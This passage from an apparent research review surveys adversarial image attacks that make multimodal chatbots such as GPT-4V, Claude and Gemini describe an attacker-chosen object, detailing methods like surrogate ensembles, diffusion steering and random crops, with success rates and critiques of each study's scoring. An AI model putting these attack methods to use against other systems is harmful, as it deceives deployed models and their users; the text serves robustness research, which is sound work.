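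The objection about other kinds of changes is still partly valid. In the 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues tested their chatbot on pictures with simulated bad weather, blur and other ordinary defects. The caption score fell by 57% from the mildest to the thickest fog setting, compared with 14% for ordinary CLIP. It fell by 96% as contrast got worse, compared with 31% for ordinary CLIP. The hardened encoder did better than CLIP on compressed and grainy pictures, whose defects resemble the changes it was trained to resist.

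Malik and colleagues also tried giving the chatbot both encoders, which might have kept the accuracy of one and the resistance of the other. Adding ordinary CLIP raised the COCO score for unaltered pictures from 110.4 to 125.9, almost what CLIP achieved alone. But it lowered the score under attack at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could target the weaker encoder.

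## Studies of 2024 that tried to make the chatbots report a chosen object

Some errors in the Bard study might have come from the grain in the pictures or from strict grading of vague answers. In 2024 three groups ran tests in which these explanations are much less likely. They chose in advance what the chatbot should report, such as a skateboarder where the photograph showed a bird, and counted only matching answers as successes.

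Random noise might well stop a chatbot from recognising a bird, but it is very unlikely to make the chatbot report a skateboarder. A targeted test can therefore mostly do without the random-noise control that the Bard study lacked. Vague answers are also easier to score, because an answer like "soft dark and pale shapes" does not mention a skateboarder. Chance can still produce a few successes if the target is a common object, since a chatbot that cannot recognise the image probably answers "dog" more often than "beetle".

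The attacker's task is harder, however, because the picture's embedding has to be close to one particular point in the closed model as well as in the surrogates. A low success rate also doesn't mean that the chatbot read the pictures correctly, because the attack fails even when the chatbot gives a wrong answer, such as calling the bird a teapot, if that isn't the object the attacker chose.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Adversarial Examples Generation for Visual-Language Models under Targeted Transfer Scenarios*, built AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses an image generator. The *MultiTrust* benchmark included a targeted version of SSA-CWA, the method from the Bard study. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a network that produces the noise for any target in a single pass.

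| | Guo and colleagues | *MultiTrust* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four versions of CLIP | Six encoders of the CLIP type | One version of CLIP, two other encoders |
| Budget | None for AdvDiffVLM | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Images per chatbot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target | A caption | The name of an object | A photograph |
| Judge | Not stated | GPT-4 | The attacked chatbot |
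| Success | Description includes the caption's main object | Description mentions the object | Chatbot calls the target's caption at least partially relevant |

### Steering an image generator towards the target

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. It starts from pure noise and takes a little away at each step until a plausible picture remains. The direction in which a noisy picture becomes more plausible is known as the score, written ∇ log p(x). Guo and colleagues add a second direction at every step, one that makes the picture look more like the target to the surrogates. The program then follows

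∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ Σᵢ wᵢ cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(x_tar))

As before, fᵢ(x) is the embedding that surrogate i gives to picture x. The picture x_tar shows the target, cos is the cosine similarity, s sets how hard the program steers, and wᵢ is the weight of each surrogate. (The paper prints the second term with a minus sign. Under the usual definition of the score, that would steer the picture away from the target, so it's presumably a slip in the notation.)

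For the photograph of a bird, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a caption about a child doing a skateboard trick, and the open image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture of it. This becomes x_tar.
2. The program adds noise to the photograph, but stops while the bird is still recoverable.
3. It removes the noise again step by step, following the combined direction.
4. At each step it also restores a small patch of the original photograph, most often in the areas that matter for recognising the bird. This keeps a visible skateboarder from forming in one spot and spreads the traces of the target across the picture.
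5. It feeds the result back into stage 2 and repeats the process, for ten passes in all.

The weights change as the program runs. If similarity to the target rises quickly on one version of CLIP, the program lowers that version's weight so that the others can catch up. With the paper's settings, if the similarity rises by 10% on one version in a single step and stays the same on the other three, the first gets a weight of 0.86 and the others each get 1.06.

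AdvDiffVLM sets no limit on how far each pixel value can change, which could make comparisons with the older attacks unfair, since an attacker with no limit could paint the chosen object over the original one. Guo and colleagues therefore measured how closely the altered pictures resembled the originals, using a standard index of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. AdvDiffVLM's pictures scored 0.70, and those from two attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255 scored 0.69 and 0.65. On average, AdvDiffVLM seems to have changed the pictures about as much as those two attacks, although it may have changed single pixel values by far more than 16 steps.

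A revised version of the paper gives results for four commercial chatbots. The photographs came from the same set as those in the Bard study, and the captions came from COCO. For comparison, the researchers ran an attack called SIA-CWA, which combines the common weakness attack with SIA, a method that cuts the picture into blocks and transforms each block at random instead of changing the picture's frequencies.

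| Chatbot | No attack | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0% | 35% | 37% |
| Gemini | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| ERNIE Bot | 0% | 50% | 58% |

The column of zeros shows that the chatbots never reported the target by accident when they described the original photographs. Even Gemini's rate of 17%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 26%, is well above that baseline.

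In these examples, the chatbots' descriptions matched the target captions only in part. For the skateboarding caption, GPT-4V described a skateboarder on a ramp but didn't mention the child or the stairs, which still seems a fair success. In an example with open chatbots, the target caption described a smiling man holding two plates of food. One chatbot described a man's legs on a table with food on it, and another described a man holding an apple and a basket with a crab inside. Guo and colleagues present both descriptions as successes, but a stricter grader might well reject them.

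AdvDiffVLM scored higher than SIA-CWA on all four commercial chatbots, but its total was only 138 successes out of 400, against 122 for SIA-CWA. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time, so they are weak evidence for the paper's claim that AdvDiffVLM transfers better. The difference in speed is much clearer, with AdvDiffVLM taking 139 seconds per picture and SIA-CWA taking 732.

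ERNIE Bot had the highest success rate even though it answered in Chinese and the target captions were in English. One would expect this from an attack that works on the picture's embedding, before the chatbot writes any text.

### SSA-CWA in the same study

Guo and colleagues tested SSA-CWA on open chatbots but not on the commercial ones. The table shows average success rates on four of the open chatbots, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and Img2LLM, none of which uses an encoder from the ensemble.

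| How the program varies the picture | Plain averaging | Common weakness attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3% | 5% |
| Random frequencies (SSA) | 19% | 26% |
| Random blocks (SIA) | 50% | 57% |

AdvDiffVLM averaged 65%.

In these results, the common weakness attack raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons (three ways of varying the picture on four chatbots), though sometimes by less than a percentage point. In the later classifier benchmarks, it did no better than plain averaging. The chatbot results are probably more relevant because the surrogates were vision encoders, as in the Bard study.

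The way the program varied the picture mattered far more. Replacing random frequencies with random blocks raised the common weakness attack's success rate from 26% to 57%. The Bard study used random frequencies, so an attacker at the time could probably have exceeded its 22%.

The researchers also passed the altered pictures through diffusion purification. Afterwards, SSA-CWA succeeded against the four open chatbots between 0% and 2.8% of the time, and SIA-CWA between 1.5% and 4.0%. AdvDiffVLM still succeeded between 10.2% and 18.0% of the time, perhaps because it had used a diffusion model to make its changes look like part of a natural picture.

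This result seems to contradict the companion paper to the Bard study, where SSA-CWA nearly always misled a purified classifier at 16/255, but both could be right. Purification may stop a chatbot from reporting the skateboarder without making it recognize the bird, in which case a targeted attack has failed but an untargeted one would have succeeded. Purification may therefore be much better at preventing the attacker's chosen answer than at restoring the correct one. Testing this would require counting how often the chatbots described the purified pictures correctly.

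### SSA-CWA against GPT-4V and Claude 3

*MultiTrust* ran both forms of SSA-CWA on the same 100 photographs. It used six surrogates, twice as many as the Bard study, but 50 rounds instead of 500.

In the untargeted test, GPT-4V failed without a warning in 40% to 69% of cases, depending on how many of its noise reports also named the right object. The Bard study's 45% falls within that range, so the results give no reason to think that GPT-4V became easier or harder to mislead between the two tests.

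It isn't clear that the graders in 2023 counted every noise report as an error. Unless they did, comparing the 45% with the full 69% of answers that didn't name the right object is not a fair way to conclude that the newer ensemble worked better. The judge was also different, since people apparently graded the Bard study.

For the targeted test, the researchers used the fact that encoders of the CLIP type come in pairs. One half turns pictures into embeddings and the other half does the same for text, and training brings a picture and its caption close together. The program could therefore pull the picture towards a word:

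minimise Σᵢ D(fᵢ(x), gᵢ(y′)), subject to ‖x − x_nat‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here gᵢ is the text half of surrogate i, y′ is the name of the target, and D is the distance between the two embeddings. The researchers drew each target at random from their list of simplified labels, excluding anything that was in the picture. In one example, the photograph showed a butterfly and the target was a parrot.

The table shows the four commercial models and two open ones. The first two result columns are for the untargeted attack, and the last two are for the targeted attack.

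| Model | Named the right object | Reported noise | Named the target | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 31% | 29% | 27% | 64% |
| Claude 3 | 31% or less | 2% | 26% | 14% |
| Gemini-Pro | 31% or less | 5% | 27% or more | 12% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 31% or less | 1% | Over 50% | 5% |
| CogVLM (open) | 43% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| InternVL-Chat (open) | 48% | 0% | 34% | 2% |

The limits for Gemini-Pro follow from the rankings, where GPT-4V came third in the untargeted test and second in the targeted test. Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, did much worse than GPT-4V and Claude 3 in the targeted test, as did more than half of the 21 models.

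The researchers rank Claude 3 and GPT-4V as the most resistant to the targeted attack. With 100 pictures, though, there is no real difference between 26%, 27% and 28%, and even the gap between these and InternVL-Chat's 34% could easily be due to chance.

Claude 3's good result may also be partly due to how it describes images. In a separate test with drawings, paintings and other stylised pictures, it named the main object only 81.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4V. The researchers explain that Claude 3 tended to describe shapes and colours in detail without naming the object correctly. A chatbot that does this will probably also name the attacker's target less often, even if the altered picture misleads its encoder as badly as it misleads those of other chatbots.

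GPT-4V reported noise more than twice as often under the targeted attack as under the untargeted one, although both changed each pixel by at most 16/255. According to *MultiTrust*, the targeted attack has to add recognisable features of the target, which makes the picture look noisier.

These warnings make GPT-4V's 27% hard to interpret. The share of cases in which it named the target without a warning could be anywhere from zero to 27%, depending on how many of the answers naming the target also included one. One published example suggests that at least some did. GPT-4V called the picture low-resolution and hard to make out, then described a banner "resembling a menu" near a castle-like building. The target was apparently a menu, since another model described one in the same picture. GPT-4 had to decide only whether a description mentioned the target, so it may have counted this hedged answer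 as a success.

The same rule would accept a description of a butterfly sitting next to a parrot. A targeted success in this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot missed the real object, so targeted successes are not necessarily a subset of the untargeted failures.

SSA-CWA might have done better than 26% and 27% if it had aimed at a picture of the target instead of its name. Guo and colleagues used a picture because earlier work had found that attacks aimed at a picture transfer better.

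### Asking the chatbot whether a caption fits

SSA-CWA and AdvDiffVLM both run a new search for every picture. Zhang and colleagues instead did nearly all of the computation in a single long training run. Their generator takes the embedding of a target photograph and returns noise of at most 16/255. The attacker can add this noise to any other photograph, and the surrogate should then identify the result as the target.

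To train the generator, the researchers used LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. For each picture in a batch, the generator produces noise from its embedding, and the program adds that noise to an unrelated picture. If zᵢ is the embedding of picture i, and zᵢ′ is the embedding of the unrelated picture carrying the noise made for it, training lowers

−(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ′/τ) ]

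The batch has n pictures, and τ controls how strictly the formula treats near misses. The value is low when each noisy picture matches its own target and none of the others in the batch. This training needs no labels, because every picture serves as its own target. After 520,000 steps with one version of CLIP, the researchers added two more encoders as surrogates and trained the generator further.

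The commercial test used 100 target photographs from COCO, with the altered pictures sent to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each chatbot received a picture with a text about the target and had to rate the text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the picture, rather than describe the picture itself. A rating of highly or partially relevant counted as a success.

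| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, two versions | 0% and 0% | 0% and 2% |
| SU, two versions | 0% and 0% | 11% and 12% |
| SASD-WS, two versions | 1% and 5% | 25% and 28% |
| AnyAttack | 31% | 38% |

This test is lenient because the question already contains the answer the attacker wants. The chatbot only has to find some trace of a surfer when the text mentions one, not identify a surfer unprompted. The "partially relevant" option makes the test even more lenient. If the text is about a man on a surfboard and the chatbot detects a man in a kitchen, it could reasonably choose that option. The published rates don't separate partial matches from full ones.

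The chatbots are unlikely to have simply agreed with whatever text they got. With pictures from AttackVLM, an older method that also adds computed noise, they called the text relevant at most 2% of the time. AnyAttack's pictures must therefore have contained something of the target that the chatbots could pick up, though it is unclear how much.

Tests on open chatbots suggest that they often picked up little of the target from the attacked pictures. When InstructBLIP described AnyAttack's pictures freely, its captions got a CIDEr score of 20.3 for agreement with human captions of the target. The weakest attack got 3.3, so the target had some influence. But LLaVA scored 126.5 on ordinary COCO pictures in the tests of hardened encoders by Malik and colleagues, and the difference between the two chatbots can hardly explain the whole gap. If Gemini and GPT-4o mini had described the pictures in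 their own words, they would probably have reported the target less often than 31% and 38% of the time.

Much of AnyAttack's lead over other attacks may come from its ensemble of surrogate models, which an attacker could use without training a generator for 520,000 steps. The rival methods apparently used one surrogate each, while the version of AnyAttack tested on commercial models used three. In a test where an open model judged whether a sentence fitted a picture, AnyAttack succeeded 17.5% of the time with CLIP as its only surrogate, compared with 24.8% for the best rival. Adding the other two encoders raised its success rate to 44.8%.

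Zhang and colleagues also report that their attack transfers to Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, but for these two they give only example responses from the public websites. The examples show that the attack can work, but not how often, because readers can't tell how many pictures the researchers tried before getting them. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. AttackVLM's better result on GPT-4o mini was 2 successes out of 100, so even that method could have supplied two such examples.

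### Does an unusual encoder protect a chatbot?

In the untargeted *MultiTrust* test, two open models named the right object most often, InternVL-Chat in 48% of cases and CogVLM in 43%. Most of the 21 models fell below 20%. The researchers think that the encoders were responsible. The attackers and most of the models used encoders derived from CLIP. InternVL-Chat uses InternViT-6B and CogVLM uses EVA2-CLIP-E, which are larger than the usual encoders and differ considerably from the six surrogates.

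Results from Guo and colleagues fit this explanation. One of the open models they attacked, UniDiffuser, encodes images with a version of CLIP that they also used as a surrogate. Plain averaging, the weakest attack in their comparison, made UniDiffuser report the target 99.1% of the time, but it succeeded only 0.9% to 4.5% of the time on the four chatbots with other encoders.

The evidence that the two unusual encoders themselves helped is weaker. Both are large as well as unusual, and two models aren't enough to tell which property helped. Their lead also depends on whether a response that reports noise counts as a failed attack. If it does, the attack succeeded against InternVL-Chat in 52% of cases, so GPT-4V, with its range of 40% to 69%, may have resisted better. In the targeted test, the attack succeeded against both open models at least as often as against GPT-4V and Claude 3.

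*MultiTrust* points out that any protection from an unusual encoder could also disappear once an attacker adds that encoder to the ensemble, and both of these encoders are public.

Differences between encoders may also explain much of the difference between the commercial products. If attacks rarely succeed on a chatbot in one study, its encoder might be hard to mislead in general, or it might have little in common with that study's surrogates. The results for AnyAttack and its rivals fit the second explanation. The better version of SASD-WS succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but AnyAttack's rates of 38% and 31% are too close to show a real difference. If Gemini were harder to mislead in general, the gap would probably have shrunk less with a different method and surrogates.

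ERNIE Bot's rates of 58% under AdvDiffVLM and 50% under SIA-CWA are close to MiniGPT-4's (58.6% and 47.8%). MiniGPT-4 has the same vision encoder as BLIP-2, and that encoder was one of the three surrogates in the Bard study. ERNIE Bot may have relied on a similar open encoder, but two pairs of similar numbers are weak evidence, and the two chatbots weren't tested with the same photographs and questions.

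The four companies' products came out in the same order in both studies, which is evidence of a more general difference between them. ERNIE Bot was the easiest to mislead in both 2023 and 2024, followed by GPT-4V, Microsoft's chatbot and Google's. A random order would repeat only once in 24 times. The attack and most of the surrogates changed between the studies, and at least Google changed its model. But both ensembles included CLIP, so the order may partly reflect how closely each product's encoder resembled CLIP. The products' defenses may also have contributed. Microsoft's chatbot used a model from OpenAI, yet attacks on it succeeded less often than attacks on GPT-4V in both studies, and *MultiTrust* suggests that commercial systems may filter noise out of uploads. Testing the same products with several attacks that share no surrogates would show whether the order holds.

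## Whether the attacks still work on later models

Nobody can repeat the Bard study on the products it tested, because their makers have replaced them. The study's method, SSA-CWA, rarely makes newer chatbots report an object the attacker chose. But computing noise on open models and uploading the altered image still works. By August 2026, the best attack of this kind succeeded more than half the time on every new commercial model it was tested on.

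### What researchers can still reproduce

Anyone can still make the images, because Dong and colleagues published the code for their attacks on embeddings and on sentences, and the surrogate models are public. They also released 200 finished images and invited people to try them on other models.

Uploading the 200 images to a current chatbot would test only that chatbot, so the result couldn't confirm or refute the 45% success rate reported for GPT-4V. Nobody can regrade the original chatbots' answers either, because the researchers published only totals and a few examples.

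The untargeted test in *MultiTrust* comes closest to a replication, and its range for GPT-4V includes the original 45%. This gives the original result some support, although the two studies shared several researchers. Apparently, no one has repeated the untargeted test with this method on Bing Chat or ERNIE Bot.

### The older attacks on the models of 2025

In 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced a targeted attack, M-Attack, and compared it with older attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. It used 100 photographs from the same competition set as the Bard study. The perturbation budget was 16/255, except for AdvDiffVLM, which has none. Each chatbot described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success.

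| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

In the first row, SSA-CWA's success rates of 45% and 9% on OpenAI's models aren't directly comparable, because the 45% came from an untargeted test, while the 9% counts only descriptions that resemble the chosen target. The targeted test in *MultiTrust*, where SSA-CWA reached 27% on GPT-4V, is a fairer comparison with the 9%. But the two targeted tests used different surrogates and judges, so the drop from 27% to 9% can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

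SSA-CWA, the older method, also affected the models more often than these low rates suggest. When it failed, GPT-4o still gave a vague description, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", 21% of the time. Claude 3.5 did so 29% of the time and Gemini 2.0 75% of the time. Gemini therefore described about 72 of the 100 pictures vaguely and 4 as the target, so it could have described only about 24 correctly. It may have confidently described some of those 24 as a third object, which the paper doesn't count. An untargeted test of SSA-CWA on Gemini 2.0 might well have produced a high success rate.

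### Why AdvDiffVLM scored 37% in one study and 2% in another

Guo and colleagues had reported 37% for AdvDiffVLM on GPT-4V, so 2% on GPT-4o is a striking fall. Several things changed between the two tests:

- GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4V.
- Guo and colleagues, who named no judge, looked for the target's main object in the description, while the later test used a similarity score with a threshold of 0.3.
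- The first test used generated pictures as targets, while the later one apparently used photographs.
- Each group used its own sample of 100 photographs.
- The inventors of AdvDiffVLM ran the first test, and the inventors of a rival attack ran the second.

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, so it is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers also labelled each target with several keywords by hand, and only 2% of GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of them.

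A later test suggests that the 2% result was partly due to how the rival group ran the attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) tested AdvDiffVLM again on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a stricter threshold of 0.5. Jia had helped develop AdvDiffVLM and presumably knew how to run it well. It succeeded 11.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 27.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. It would be odd for the attack to do so much better on newer models under a stricter threshold if 2% had been a fair measure of it.

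### GPT-4V and GPT-4o on the same pictures

In *MMDT*, a large benchmark of safety and reliability, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested old and new models on the same images, which makes the comparison easier to trust. They altered COCO photographs so that their embeddings moved towards those of chosen target images, and kept the 1,948 that misled the surrogate models. Then they measured how often other models still answered correctly.

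| Task | Pictures | GPT-4V correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 1,064 | 91.5% | 97.7% |
| Recognising attributes | 607 | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| Judging positions | 277 | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| All | 1,948 | 85.3% | 90.0% |

GPT-4o made about a quarter as many errors as GPT-4V in the object task, a difference far too large to be due to chance with more than 1,000 pictures. Either of the smaller gaps in the other two tasks could be due to chance. Both models got about half of the questions about positions wrong, but models often do poorly on such questions with ordinary pictures too, so the noise can't account for all of those errors.

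Xu and colleagues conclude that newer models in a family are more robust, which seems right for these images. But being newer didn't protect GPT-4o from M-Attack, which made it give a description resembling the target 95% of the time. A model can score high on a fixed set of adversarial images because it is robust or because the images are weak, and the images in Xu and colleagues' test were evidently weak.

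### What random crops add

M-Attack is simpler than SSA-CWA because it has no flatness step, makes no changes of frequency and takes an ordinary average over its surrogates. At each of 300 steps, the program cuts out a random piece covering between half and all of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and passes it to three versions of CLIP. It then moves every pixel value in the piece by one level out of 255, in the direction calculated to bring the piece's embedding closer to that of the target picture or a random piece of the target.

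The researchers noticed that noise from failed attacks was spread almost evenly over the picture and showed no clear detail of the target. They argue that cropping corrects this because the next piece is always unpredictable, so the program has to put recognisable features of the target into many overlapping regions. A chatbot with a different encoder may then detect some of them.

Their tests support at least part of this explanation. Without crops, the altered picture came closest to the target on the surrogates but misled the chatbots least. Designers of ensemble attacks had worried about this kind of overfitting, and cropping appears to reduce it. Cropping the altered picture was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. The pieces also had to be large enough: when they covered only 10% to 40% of the picture, success fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5.

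The ensemble still mattered. Success dropped by about 40% when the attack used a single surrogate. Which surrogate mattered most depended on the chatbot:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g-14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

(Claude's 26% here is slightly below the 29% in the main comparison, where the researchers used a step size that had worked better on Claude.)

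ViT-B/32 divides a picture into large squares and ViT-g-14 into small ones. Without ViT-B/32, an attacker would have almost always failed against Claude 3.5 and almost always succeeded against GPT-4o. A chatbot's apparent robustness can therefore depend on whether the attacker uses one particular model.

M-Attack also needs fairly large pixel changes. With changes limited to 8/255, it succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. With a limit of 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

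Models that reason at length before answering were no better at resisting the attacks. M-Attack reached 94% on OpenAI's o1 and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. The researchers suggest that these models reason only in text and have much the same vision components as the ordinary versions. If the encoder has already misread a bird as a skateboarder, more reasoning won't correct the error.

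### How close the descriptions came to the target

The 95% success rate on GPT-4o depends on lenient scoring. Under the judge's instructions, two descriptions score from 0.3 to 0.5 if they share a general theme but differ in content, and at least 0.5 if they describe the same subject. Scores below 0.5 can still count as successes, so if the target shows a child eating cake, a description of adults at a dinner party might qualify.

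The keyword test is stricter. For a child eating cake, the keywords were "kid", "eating" and "cake".

| Keywords matched under M-Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| At least half | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The last row probably understates the attack's success, because a chatbot shown the real photograph of the child may also leave out a keyword, and the paper gives no figure for how often that happens. The middle row seems the most sensible summary. SSA-CWA scored 6%, 2% and 3% on that measure, and never matched all the keywords.

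The researchers also repeated the comparison with 1,000 pictures. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate was 86.8% at a lenient threshold of 0.3, slightly below the "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle, and fell to 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. AnyAttack's rate fell much faster, from 41.9% at 0.3 to 8.2% at 0.5, so about four-fifths of its successes at 0.3 had only a theme in common with the target. On Claude 3.5, M-Attack scored slightly lower than AnyAttack at 0.3, 19.4% against 21.1%.

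### Attacks on the models of 2026

By 2026 M-Attack had become the baseline that new attacks had to beat. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced O-Attack, which uses the same three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Earlier attacks compared pictures using only the last layer of each encoder, while O-Attack uses several late layers, where pictures and captions with the same meaning are already close together. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during the search and penalises images that match the target well on some surrogates and badly on others. This penalty has much the same aim as the common weakness attack.

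Across ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1% and M-Attack 36.2%.

| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |

Since both attacks used the same surrogates, the difference must come from the method. Nie and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort did not reliably protect against the attacks and could strengthen their effect.

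IAU-FOA, an attack by Jia and colleagues, sorts the small patches of each picture into ten groups and matches the groups of the altered picture to similar groups in the target. At every step it also uses copies with different brightness and colour balance, so that the noise still works after such changes. In a test on six commercial models, the average success rate fell by 18 points without these copies and by about 16 without the group matching.

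Tests in August 2026 compared the attack with M-Attack-v2, the successor to M-Attack, and with MPCAttack, which combines encoders trained in different ways. The tests covered five newer models, with 1,000 image pairs for each and a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
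| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. Meeting the threshold also requires the same subject. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 61.4% under that rule, so these rates are more impressive than they look beside the 95%.

Every group reports that its own attack is the best, so these claims call for some caution. Jia and colleagues chose their settings by testing on 100 pairs against six commercial models. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on those pairs and 75.0% on the full 1,000. The gap is probably due to the 100 pairs being easier rather than to tuning, since the two rival attacks also averaged about 10 points more on them.

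Cleaning the pictures first reduced the success of IAU-FOA but didn't stop it. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and a trained purifier called DISCO lowered it to 58.7%.

Another attack starts with a coarse version of the target and sharpens it in stages. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* that it beat seven earlier attacks on a set of twelve models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7.

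### VISTA and a problem with its data

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) describes an attack called VISTA. It covers small parts of the photograph with grey squares and asks a chatbot about each altered copy. If the answer changes a lot, the covered part probably matters, so VISTA concentrates its noise there. It computes the noise on eight surrogates. One version of VISTA sends its questions to the open model Qwen3-VL and none to the commercial chatbot. The other asks the chatbot under attack 121 questions per picture, so it does not rely on transfer alone.

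The table gives results for 100 pairs of pictures, with the lenient threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| AnyAttack | 5% | 31% | 8% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, asking the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

SSA-CWA did about as badly as it had in 2025. VISTA beat M-Attack only on Claude, and M-Attack did just as well on the other two models. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the success rates of the stronger version of VISTA to 69%, 59% and 31%. The judge seems reliable. Three people checked 300 answers without knowing its verdicts, and their majority agreed with it 93.7% of the time.

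The figures for Claude are harder to accept. Jia and colleagues tested M-Attack on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got 42.5% where Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got 9%. For AdvDiffVLM they got 27.7% where the VISTA paper has 0%. Jia and colleagues' rates are higher even though they used a stricter threshold, which can only lower a success rate, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. They asked for descriptions of at most 25 words, which may have led the chatbot to settle on one subject. They also gave M-Attack two extra surrogates, but Nie and colleagues got 42.8% on Claude 4.6 with only the original three, so the extra surrogates probably aren't the reason.

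Some of the VISTA paper's data also can't be right. For the smaller budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, it gives 24 figures for VISTA on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 23 are identical to the figures that the M-Attack paper published in 2025 for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which is not plausibly a coincidence. Someone may have pasted in the wrong rows by accident, but those rows are not evidence about VISTA, and they make the rest of the paper harder to rely on.

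The paper reports 92% success for 100 VISTA images that the researchers uploaded by hand to the public websites, compared with an average of 79% in the main test of the same version. The higher rate would be unsurprising if they picked images that had already worked.

### Which makers' models resist most

M-Attack is the best attack for comparing models over time because two groups measured it on 1,000 pictures with a threshold of 0.5. The first column shows results from the group that invented it, and the second shows results from Jia and colleagues.

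| Maker | Models tested in 2025 | Models tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 61.4% | GPT-5.4: 21.9%; GPT-5.5: 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 44.4% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 31.2%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 30.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 42.5%; Claude Opus 4.8: 53.5% |

In 2025 Anthropic's models resisted the attacks most by a wide margin, but a year later the order had reversed and OpenAI's resisted most. Among the newest models, all three attacks did worst on the GPT-5.6 family. Nie and colleagues also found that, of the three models they tested, M-Attack worked least well on GPT-5.4 and best on Claude 4.6. Only the VISTA paper still shows Claude resisting most, and its figures deserve less weight.

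The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2026 tests used more surrogates and shorter descriptions. Extra surrogates normally help the attacker, so they can't explain why M-Attack did worse on OpenAI's and Google's newer models, but they might explain a little of its better result on Anthropic's.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows why Claude changed. Its newer encoder may have more in common with CLIP, which all these attacks rely on. Or Claude may have become better at naming what is in a picture, a weakness of Claude 3, and so also name more of what an attacker has hidden there.

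OpenAI's lead offers little reassurance. M-Attack failed against GPT-5.4 about 70% to 80% of the time, but O-Attack, which used the same three surrogate models, succeeded in 77.2% of cases.

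## Whether a misread picture amounts to a security failure

Many researchers treat the misreading of pictures as a security problem. Dong and colleagues write that chatbots can inherit the weaknesses of vision encoders, which creates security and safety risks in practical use. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Commercial chatbots share weaknesses with open vision encoders.
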